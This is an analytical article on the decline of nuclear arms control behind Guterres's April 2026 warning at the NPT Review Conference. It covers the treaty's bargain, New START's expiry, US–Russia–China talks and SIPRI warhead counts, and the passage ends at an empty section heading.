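# The decline of nuclear arms control behind António Guterres's April 2026 warning on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

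## The speech and the treaty it addressed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) was agreed in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It has 190 parties, or 191 counting North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. Most of these states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Five that already had them have promised to negotiate disarmament, and all parties may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The parties normally meet every five years at a Review Conference to assess how well the treaty is working. The eleventh ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. On its first day, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that arms control was dying, that warhead numbers were rising, and that artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing were adding to the nuclear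 danger.

### The bargain

In the mid-1960s many informed observers expected the number of nuclear-armed states to keep growing. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and about a dozen other countries, including West Germany, Japan, Sweden, India and Israel, seemed technically able to follow within ten years. Both superpowers wanted to stop this, for reasons set out in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The United States feared that a nuclear-armed ally might drag it into a war it could not control. The Soviet Union saw that it might soon share borders with several nuclear powers. The two governments co-chaired the negotiations in Geneva and settled the wording of the treaty's first two articles between themselves.

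The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out its central bargain in five of its eleven articles. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other states get them. Under Article II, the other parties agree not to receive such weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. Article III requires these other parties to accept safeguards, which are outside checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI deals with disarmament.

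The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. A country that tested its first bomb after that date can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and would have to give up its nuclear weapons. France and China took no part in negotiating the treaty and joined only in 1992.

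The wording of Article VI matters for what Guterres went on to ask. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional weapons. India, Mexico and others had wanted a list of priorities, starting with a ban on all nuclear tests, but the treaty mentions a test ban only in its preamble. The article commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate but, as the James Martin Center's history points out, not to reach an agreement or carry one out. Lawyers still argue over how much it demands, and *The Meaning of Article VI*, a chapter of legal analysis, describes the exact scope of the obligation as uncertain.

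The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body that began work in 1957, before the treaty existed, checks that non-nuclear-weapon states keep their side of the bargain. These states sign what the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* calls a comprehensive agreement. They declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors verify that none of it goes into weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but they have volunteered certain facilities, and the agency chooses some of these to inspect.

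Under the original system, inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that a state had declared, which left a large gap. In 1991, inspectors acting on a Security Council mandate uncovered the full extent of the secret weapons effort Iraq had pursued while a party to the treaty. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model additional protocol, an extra agreement that gives it wider information and access so that it can look for what a state has not declared. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an additional protocol in force by June 2025, while three non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT had yet to bring even the basic agreement into force.

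### The four nuclear-armed states outside

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the treaty recognises only five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and declared that they had them. Israel has not declared any, but outside observers widely believe it has them too. All three allow the IAEA to inspect particular items and facilities, but these inspections do not cover their weapons programmes. South Sudan, which has no nuclear weapons, has not joined the treaty either.

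North Korea joined the treaty and later announced its withdrawal. Article X allows a party to leave if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, provided that it gives three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in 1993, then suspended it during talks with the United States with one day left. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear threats, the general view is that the three months started again and the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, but the parties have never issued a statement to that effect. The Security Council "did nothing", according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. At a preparatory meeting in spring 2003, the chairman kept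 North Korea's nameplate in his own custody to prevent a debate about whether the country was still a member.

That is why counts of the treaty's members differ by one. Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* reports that the parties still do not agree on North Korea's status. North Korea has tested six nuclear devices since announcing its withdrawal. In May 2026, during the Review Conference, its UN envoy repeated that the treaty did not bind it, Euronews (2026) reported.

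### How a Review Conference decides

The review conferences exist because two American allies, West Germany and Italy, did not want to renounce nuclear weapons permanently when they could not be sure that US protection would last. They asked for a chance to leave the treaty at fixed intervals. They instead got a review after five years, which the parties could choose to repeat, and a decision after twenty-five years on whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

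The treaty does not require a Review Conference to produce a document, but the parties have tried every time to agree on one by consensus, which in practice means that no state objects. In *The False Binary*, Hartwell and Spilman (2026), two researchers at the think tank BASIC, count four successes, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. They argue that agreeing on a document is too narrow a test of a conference's success, since the conference that made the treaty permanent was not one of the four. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed text.

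The treaty's review conferences decide by consensus more from habit than because the rules require it. Under the draft rules of procedure, included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), delegates must make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the president must defer the vote for 48 hours and keep seeking agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide the matter, provided it includes more than half of the states taking part. Each party has one vote, and the nuclear-weapon states have no veto.

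The parties try hard to avoid using these powers, as the first day of the 2026 conference showed. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, had nominated Iran as one of the conference's vice-presidents. The United States called this an "affront to the NPT", and Australia, Britain, France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates also objected. Elections need only a simple majority, but Lennon reported in *As warheads proliferate, decades old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve*, for UN News, that the objectors agreed to dissociate themselves from the decision and let it pass without a vote.

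Review conferences customarily adopt their final documents by consensus, so a state accused of breaking the treaty can block any sentence about itself. In 2000, negotiators were able to agree on wording that criticized North Korea, whose delegation was absent. Iraq's delegation was present, and a dispute over how to describe Iraq's record delayed the whole document past the conference's deadline.

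### What Guterres argued

Guterres spoke for a little over six minutes, the last part in French, as the UN's recording, *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on (1st meeting) Review Conference of the Parties*, shows. The official English text is Guterres's *Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference of the Parties*. He began with memory. Children once practised hiding under desks, he said, families built fallout shelters, and the world has since slipped into "collective amnesia". Then came a run of short factual claims, which make up the premises of his argument. In the order in which he made them, they are:

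1. Arms control "is dying".
2. The world's military spending "soared to $2.7 trillion", a sum that he dated to the previous year and put at thirteen times the world's development aid and as much as the whole economic output of Africa.
3. The number of nuclear warheads is rising for the first time in decades.
4. Nuclear testing is "back on the table".
5. Some governments are "openly mulling" whether to acquire nuclear weapons.
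6. The NPT has been eroding "for too long": states have not met their commitments, trust is wearing thin, and the pressures towards proliferation are growing.
7. AI and quantum computing bring "new dangers" that compound the nuclear threat.

Guterres concluded that countries must keep their promises under the treaty, "without caveats" and "without conditions", by reinforcing the norm against nuclear testing, strengthening the IAEA's safeguards, and agreeing on measures to prevent nuclear war. He also concluded that the treaty must evolve. It should address how nuclear weapons and new technologies interact, help more countries benefit from nuclear science, and ensure that, for as long as nuclear weapons exist, humanity "never cedes control over their use".

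Premises 1 to 6 mostly support the first conclusion, and premise 7 supports the second. But worsening trends do not by themselves show that disarmament is the remedy. A government that relies on its arsenal to deter attack could accept all seven premises and decide to build more warheads. To make the case for disarmament, Guterres also argued, partly through rhetorical questions, that nuclear weapons "make no one safer", that the world escaped catastrophe only because leaders stood together and called a halt, and that disarmament is "the foundation of peace" and not a reward for it. This last claim is in slight tension with the treaty he was defending. In its preamble, the parties hope to ease international tension and build trust "in order to facilitate" the elimination of nuclear arsenals, which places at least some progress toward peace before disarmament.

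The demand for promises "without conditions" also touches on an old dispute over commitments that go beyond the treaty's own articles. In 2000 the parties adopted thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals completely. In 2010 they adopted a 64-point action plan that also covered non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Several nuclear-weapon states had disowned the thirteen steps by 2005, according to *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Some governments read the undertaking of 2000 as unconditional. Others replied that it bound them only politically, whereas Article VI was law, and that Article VI ties nuclear disarmament to general and complete disarmament. On this reading, a nuclear-weapon state that waits for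 the rest of the world to disarm is breaking no promise. Guterres takes the first view. In September 2026 he called nuclear disarmament "a binding legal obligation" under the treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for nuclear disarmament efforts* (2026), which is stronger than a duty to negotiate.

Guterres did not say by what process the treaty should evolve. A formal amendment looks close to impossible. It needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and then ratification by a majority that again includes all of these. Even then it would apply only to the states that had ratified it. The easier route is agreed language in a Review Conference document, which carries political weight but no legal force. Either route would address a subject new to the treaty, because no article deals with how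 a nuclear-weapon state decides to use its own weapons. The word "control" appears in Article I, but only in relation to handing weapons over to another state or body. The Arms Control Association's *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* found few states, in any regional or political group, ready to admit the need to discuss concrete proposals on AI and other disruptive technologies.

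The speech made many factual claims but gave listeners little means of checking them. Guterres cited no source for the spending figure or the warhead trend. He named AI and quantum computing but did not explain how either adds to the danger, whether through faster decisions, false alarms, broken codes or something else. He also did not define the control that he said humanity must keep. He said that "some governments" are thinking about the bomb and that testing is back on the table, but he named no state in either case. This was probably because of the setting. The conference needed every delegation's consent to whatever it produced, and the row over Iran's vice-presidency showed how quickly an accusation against one country could take over the proceedings. He was more direct at the September meeting, where he called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START,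 their expired treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces.

### What a Secretary-General can do

Guterres addressed the conference as a guest and had no vote, since only the treaty's parties do. His speech was on the agenda just before that of the head of the IAEA. The treaty gives his office no function, so he cannot order an inspection, open negotiations or make any state comply with Article VI. States deposit their ratifications with the American, British and Russian governments, which also circulate proposed amendments. A state that wants to leave notifies the other parties and the Security Council.

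Guterres spoke again on 30 November 2026, in a video message to the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a separate agreement that bans the weapons outright. He urged every country that had not yet ratified it to do so, as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reported.

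## What it means to say that arms control is dying

Guterres did not define arms control, and his claim that it is dying could be true of one kind and false of another. The most familiar kind is a numerical limit in a treaty, such as a legally binding ceiling on both governments' missiles. Another is verification, which consists of the inspections, data exchanges and advance notices by which each side checks on the other. Governments can have either without the other. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped American and Russian warheads but had no verification measures of its own. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members, eventually 34 countries, fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but it did not limit any weapons.

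Other restraints have no legal force. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that his country would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. The two countries removed thousands of warheads from ships and forward bases without a treaty or inspections. Some restraints are practices rather than promises. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no treaty that binds the nuclear-armed states forbids it outright.

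### How agreements end

A party can leave a treaty, suspend it, break it while claiming to comply, or let it expire with nothing to replace it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which it and the Soviet Union had agreed to build almost no defences against long-range missiles. They had reasoned that a country facing a shield would build more missiles to get through it. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The same reasoning applies to Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump plans for the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) warned that new American interceptors would make cuts in offensive weapons harder.

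The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 collapsed after an alleged breach. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. From 2014 Washington accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. Both governments suspended the treaty in February 2019, and it ended when the United States withdrew that August. The Open Skies Treaty survives but has lost its main purpose, because the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and the remaining members can no longer fly over either country.

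New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, went through non-compliance, suspension and expiry in turn.

### What New START limited

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which both countries base on land, as well as submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. From February 2018 each side could have no more than:

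- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers in all, including empty silos and submarine tubes.

The negotiators included unused launchers in the third limit to guard against a quick breakout. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that a country with hundreds of spare silos could otherwise fill them and overtake its rival.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out how the treaty counted warheads. Each missile counted as the number of re-entry vehicles it carried, a re-entry vehicle being the casing that protects a single warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although a large one can carry 16 to 20. Twenty bombers with 16 bombs each could therefore deliver 320 warheads but count as only 20 toward the limit. One reason for the looser rule is that bombers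 are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons in peacetime. They also take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack.

The treaty did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons, and Russia has many more short-range weapons than the United States. When the treaty was new, the Federation of American Scientists (2010), a research group that tracks nuclear forces, pointed out that it did not require either country to destroy any warheads and that it allowed almost as many deployed strategic warheads as the Moscow Treaty had. The treaty's counting rules also explain why outside estimates can exceed 1,550 without either country having cheated. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, put deployed warheads at 1,770 for the United States and 1,796 for Russia, but it counts every warhead at a base with operational forces, including weapons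 kept at bomber bases.

### Inspections, data and the 2023 suspension

Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so checking a limit on warheads required on-site inspections. Each side could carry out up to 18 a year at short notice. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, they learned how many warheads each missile there was supposed to carry. They chose one missile, the hosts opened its front section with the warheads covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. Because the hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, they risked being caught if they gave a false figure for any of them.

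The two governments also exchanged figures for their whole forces twice a year. In one early exchange, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Russia declared 1,512 deployed warheads as of 1 March 2014, 112 more than six months before. This exchange went ahead even though Russian troops were taking over Crimea at the time. Between exchanges, each side told the other when it moved, converted or scrapped a missile. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 such notices.

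Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine. The treaty contains no right to suspend, and the United States called the move legally invalid, but it responded by withholding its own data and notices. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits and keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

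For its last three years, then, New START set limits without the means of checking them. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Washington thought that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but assessed "with high confidence" that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits. That confidence is some evidence that the limits held without inspections, but it would probably have faded as the information from twelve years of inspections and declared figures became out of date.

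### The offer and the expiry

New START could be extended only once, for up to five years, and Presidents Joe Biden and Putin did so in 2021. By 2025 the choice was between a new agreement and an informal arrangement. On 22 September 2025 Putin said that Russia would keep to the treaty's "central quantitative restrictions" for one year after it expired if the United States did the same. He did not offer to bring back inspections or data exchanges.

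Trump made vague remarks about wanting to keep limits, but he never took up the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If such a deal existed, it had no visible result. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in proposing new initiatives.

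Guterres called the expiry a "grave moment", according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, and said that the world was without binding limits of this kind for the first time in more than half a century. However, no treaty in force capped US and Soviet long-range forces from October 1977, when the first agreement to limit strategic missiles expired, until START I took effect in 1994. SALT II, the treaty meant to follow that 1972 agreement, never came into force, but Washington and Moscow broadly respected the numbers in both until 1986. Voluntary restraint of the sort that Putin proposed therefore has a precedent that lasted about nine years.

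### What each side could add

The quickest way to enlarge either force is to put more warheads on existing missiles, which specialists call uploading. The United States has 400 ICBMs in silos with one warhead each, and 50 more silos that it could refill. The Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* estimates that this force could carry 950 warheads. Submarine missiles now carry an average of four or five warheads each. With eight each, they would carry about 1,920 in total, roughly double the present number. Together these steps would add some 1,500 warheads. The navy also closed some submarine launch tubes to meet the New START limit. Reopening them would make room for another 56 missiles and 448 warheads, but the Federation thought this unlikely and left it out of its main estimate.

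The United States already has warheads it could add to its missiles. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed and most of the rest are stored for this purpose. At least some of the land-based missiles would need new hardware to carry more than one warhead, and TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reports open questions about how long the work would take and what it would cost. The Trident missiles on submarines already carry several warheads and have room for more.

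SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) expects Russia's arsenal to grow mainly through modernised missiles that carry more warheads each. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told a Senate committee two days before the treaty expired that Russia could sprint ahead in a race to add warheads to existing missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. There is some reason to doubt this, because another test of Sarmat, Russia's new heavy ICBM, failed in 2025, and SIPRI thinks sanctions and the cost of the war in Ukraine have affected the wider programme.

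The expiry matters even if none of this happens. Both countries had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that the other would stay within the limits. The Federation of American Scientists expects that each will now plan for the worst the other could do, which depends on the other's spare capacity.

### Who should negotiate with whom

Each of the three largest nuclear powers explains the breakdown in a way that requires someone else to move first. At the Review Conference, Russia and China regretted that Washington had passed up the chance of a successor treaty and urged it to accept Putin's one-year offer, which was still open despite New START's expiry. The American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, spent much of his opening statement on China's build-up and called for multilateral talks. China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, replied that this was an attempt by the country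 with "the largest nuclear arsenal" to shift its responsibilities onto others, and that China had "no interest" in such talks. By SIPRI's figures, Russia's arsenal is larger than America's. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, reported these exchanges from New York.

China has traditionally insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it takes part, on the grounds that it has about 620 warheads while each of them has several thousand. Any three-way treaty would have to deal with that gap. Equal ceilings at the New START level would allow China to deploy far more warheads than it has, while ceilings at present levels would require it to formally accept permanent inferiority. Russia has also long argued that if China takes part, Britain and France should too.

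None of the three powers has been consistently willing to cooperate. Washington broke off its strategic talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China met American officials for arms control talks in November 2023 but then declined to follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Russia shut out the inspectors. The Arms Control Association puts most of the blame for New START's lapse on Trump, for ignoring a usable offer. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, instead names Russia's war and American worries about China as the main obstacles. The two accounts are compatible, because the war and the worries about China explain why a longer treaty was out of reach, but the one-year pause on offer required much less.

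The same disagreement shaped the outcome document that delegates tried to agree on in New York. The second revision of the draft regretted the suspension of New START and called on the United States and Russia to keep to its limits voluntarily. The third revision, circulated on 21 May, the day before the conference ended, dropped every reference to New START. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, interprets the deletion as the conference president's way around American objections, since the United States held throughout that the old two-country framework was no longer relevant. The final draft still called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

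Flatoff and Kimball found that all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to strip out specific commitments on reducing the number and role of their weapons, so this was more than an American veto over a Russian and Chinese text. Russia and China were happy to see New START's limits in the document, which would have embarrassed Washington and required nothing of China, but they were no keener than the other three on commitments that would have bound all five.

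### Whether the limits still had a point

Some American analysts think the expiry of New START was no loss. *Expiration of New START Offers Chance for U.S. To Revamp Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, calls it an opportunity to strengthen American forces against Russia and China. The negotiators chose the ceiling of 1,550 in 2010 with one large nuclear rival in mind. On this view, if the United States now has to deter two at once, possibly acting together, a ceiling that ignores China's forces leaves it with too few weapons. Russia had also broken the inspection rules, so the United States would have been bound by the treaty without being able to check Russia's compliance.

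Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, goes further and calls an extension foolish. He argues that Russia is already ahead in numbers and that China is catching up much faster than official estimates allow. His claim about China relies on a speech of 30 September 2025 in which Trump said that China would be equal in nuclear weapons within five years. From this Schneider infers that China's arsenal is growing by about 200 warheads a year, double the earlier rate.

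That inference relies heavily on one remark. SIPRI estimates that China added no more than about 20 warheads in 2025, and that even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now. SIPRI is also estimating from outside a secretive programme, but that uncertainty is unlikely to explain the gap between 20 and 200. The objection is stronger for missiles. SIPRI says China could have at least as many ICBMs as Russia or the United States by 2030, which would matter to American planners who must target silos, however many warheads China has.

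A Chinese build-up is a poor reason to free Russia from its limits. American planners already face a growing Chinese arsenal, and without the limits New START imposed, Russia's may grow too. Russia's breaches are not a decisive reason either, because they concerned inspections and data, and Washington itself saw no large-scale violation of the treaty's numerical limits.

A supporter of the treaty might add that inspections and data are valuable in themselves, since they replace guesswork about what a rival is doing. SIPRI reports that nuclear-armed states have become more secretive in recent years, partly because agreements with transparency measures have broken down. This is a good reason for a proper successor treaty but a much weaker one for accepting Putin's offer, which left out inspections. The data exchanges had already stopped in 2023.

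The objection is therefore strong against another fifteen years of New START unchanged, because that treaty did not cover China, short-range weapons or some of Russia's newer systems. It is much weaker against a one-year freeze, which either side could have abandoned. Putting extra warheads on land-based missiles would probably have taken much of that year to prepare anyway, so the main thing the United States would have given up was the chance to load more warheads onto its submarine missiles sooner. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, proposed such a freeze before the treaty expired, along with renewed notices of nuclear force movements and exercises, to keep the numbers steady while the two governments worked on something better.

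### Talks since September 2026

There was more talking in the autumn than in the spring, and at a higher level, but there were no negotiations. The White House said that Trump pressed for three-way arms control talks when he met President Xi Jinping on 24 September, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention them. China's own proposal is that nuclear-armed states agree not to use nuclear weapons first. American officials also told reporters that they had been holding quiet talks with China about its arsenal and an alleged nuclear test.

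In the week of 5 October, officials from the five nuclear-weapon states met in New York for the P5 process, an occasional, informal discussion of nuclear policy that began in 2010. None of the five governments has said publicly what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). On 20 October, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that his country had no arms control dialogue with the United States apart from occasional meetings between senior officials on the margins of UN gatherings (Mironov, *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*, 2026).

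Then, on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first such summit between the three countries' leaders. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a phrase Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first used in 1985, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and no limits on weapons. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

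The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports two details that suggest China's position may be negotiable. Xi's published statement did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins any talks. And Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had set a condition for stopping their build-up: "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" No Chinese official has confirmed Trump's account. If it is right, China was asking for a cut that would leave the United States with about 1,700 stockpiled warheads, still nearly three times China's present number. Trump called deep reductions "a hard thing", but a specific figure gives the two sides something to bargain over.

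Judgments of the summit depend on the standard applied. The day before it, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment to dialogue, with clear instructions to officials to begin, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment, but it is much less clear whether they gave the instructions. On 20 November Ryabkov said that there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue with the United States alone or among the three, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026). Five days later another Russian official, the presidential aide Yuri Ushakov, said that the three foreign ministries would continue the work and might return to nuclear risks, as Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026) reported. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) judged the result "woefully insufficient" and noted that in 2022 the same three countries,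 with Britain and France, had gone further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiate a new framework.

### What is left

If arms control means legal limits on the largest arsenals, it is already dead. The last such limit ended in February 2026, and nobody is negotiating another. The checks that went with it ended in 2023.

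Many agreements outside that category survive. Treaties from the 1960s still ban nuclear weapons in orbit and nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Regional treaties keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, Africa and several other parts of the world, and the NPT still binds nearly every state. The 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches did not depend on New START. Many countries, including the United States and Russia, also give notice of launches under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement that China has not joined. These instruments lower the risk of a misunderstanding or keep weapons out of certain places, but they do not stop the three largest nuclear powers from building more.

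The history of such talks is also more uneven than the one-way decline that Guterres's word suggests. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva and set no date for a return. Four years later the two governments signed the treaty that abolished a whole class of missile. They had advantages that their successors lack. Only two governments were negotiating, their forces were roughly equal in size, and the 1972 treaty on missile defences was still in force.

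## Whether the number of nuclear warheads is rising

Guterres told the conference that the number of nuclear warheads in the world was rising for the first time in decades. Lennon's article for UN News repeated the claim as fact, but neither gave a figure. The newest count available that week was SIPRI's estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, which The Jakarta Post's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* (2026) quoted the next day. Six weeks later, SIPRI published an estimate of 12,187 for January 2026, a decrease from the previous year. But its estimate of usable warheads rose by about 130 over the same period, so whether Guterres was right depends on which warheads he meant.

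### Deployed, stored and retired warheads

SIPRI's figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of its yearbook that sorts warheads by how close they are to use. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Some of these are on high alert, meaning they are on ballistic missiles that crews can launch at short notice. Other warheads are in central storage and would need some preparation, such as fitting certain components, before deployment. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the military stockpile of usable warheads. The total inventory is the stockpile plus retired warheads, which are still intact but awaiting dismantlement.

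| | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 3,912 | 4,012 | +100 |
| In storage | 5,702 | 5,733 | +31 |
| Military stockpile | 9,614 | 9,745 | +131 |
| Retired | 2,627 | 2,442 | −185 |
| Total inventory | 12,241 | 12,187 | −54 |

The stockpile grew by 131 warheads while the number of retired warheads fell by 185, so the total fell by 54. Guterres's statement is therefore true of usable warheads and of deployed ones, but false of all warheads. SIPRI's estimates of warheads on high alert, around 2,100 in January 2025 and between 2,100 and 2,200 a year later, are too imprecise to show a trend.

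The total may have fallen by more than 54. The United States' retired pool shrank by 135 warheads and Russia's by 130, a combined 265. The table shows a smaller drop because SIPRI listed up to 80 retired French TN 75 warheads, an old submarine type, for the first time. If those were already awaiting dismantlement in January 2025, counting them in both years gives a fall of about 134.

These counts exclude dismantled warheads, but the most important parts of those warheads remain. The United States stores nearly 20,000 plutonium pits, the cores that start a nuclear explosion, at a plant in Texas, and perhaps 4,000 of the uranium components that make up a weapon's second stage at a plant in Tennessee. It has about four times as many pits in storage as it has intact warheads.

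### How much of the rise is new weapons

| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Retired, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
| China | 600 | 620 | none |
| France | 290 | 290 | up to 80 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | none listed |
| India | 180 | 190 | none listed |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | none listed |
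| Israel | 90 | 90 | none listed |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | none listed |

Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 additional usable warheads. Kristensen and Korda explain that the Russian figure rose largely because they reassessed how many warheads belong to Russia's short-range forces. Some of the increase reflects launchers that Russia added or upgraded during 2025, but much of it consists of warheads that may have existed for years before SIPRI counted them. Outside Russia, the usable stockpile grew by 40 warheads, with 20 more in China, 10 in India and 10 in North Korea.

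The figure for deployed warheads has the same weakness. Of the 100 extra, 78 are Russian and come mainly from a reassessment. Another 10 are Chinese and 12 are Indian, and Kristensen and Korda attach "considerable uncertainty" to both figures. They think China may keep warheads on a few missiles, partly because American officials told them privately that Chinese submarines might be carrying nuclear weapons on patrol. They count some Indian warheads as deployed because India now seals some missiles in canisters and occasionally sends submarines on patrol, which would make little sense if it always stored its warheads separately.

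These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that Russia had approximately 4,600 warheads, 200 more than SIPRI's estimate of 4,400. That difference is larger than the whole year's growth in the world stockpile. Correll assigned 2,600 of the warheads to Russia's long-range forces, almost exactly SIPRI's figure, so the disagreement is about short-range weapons, the category SIPRI had just revised. Neither estimate points to a surge in short-range weapons, and the State Department reported the same month that it saw no sign of a large-scale increase in them.

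The evidence that the number of usable warheads is rising is still much better than the evidence for how much it has risen. SIPRI did not lower its estimate of any country's usable stockpile, and in three countries it found growth that does not depend on the Russian revision. But the increase of 40 warheads is only about 0.4 per cent, and SIPRI rounds most of its estimates to the nearest ten.

### The long decline since 1986

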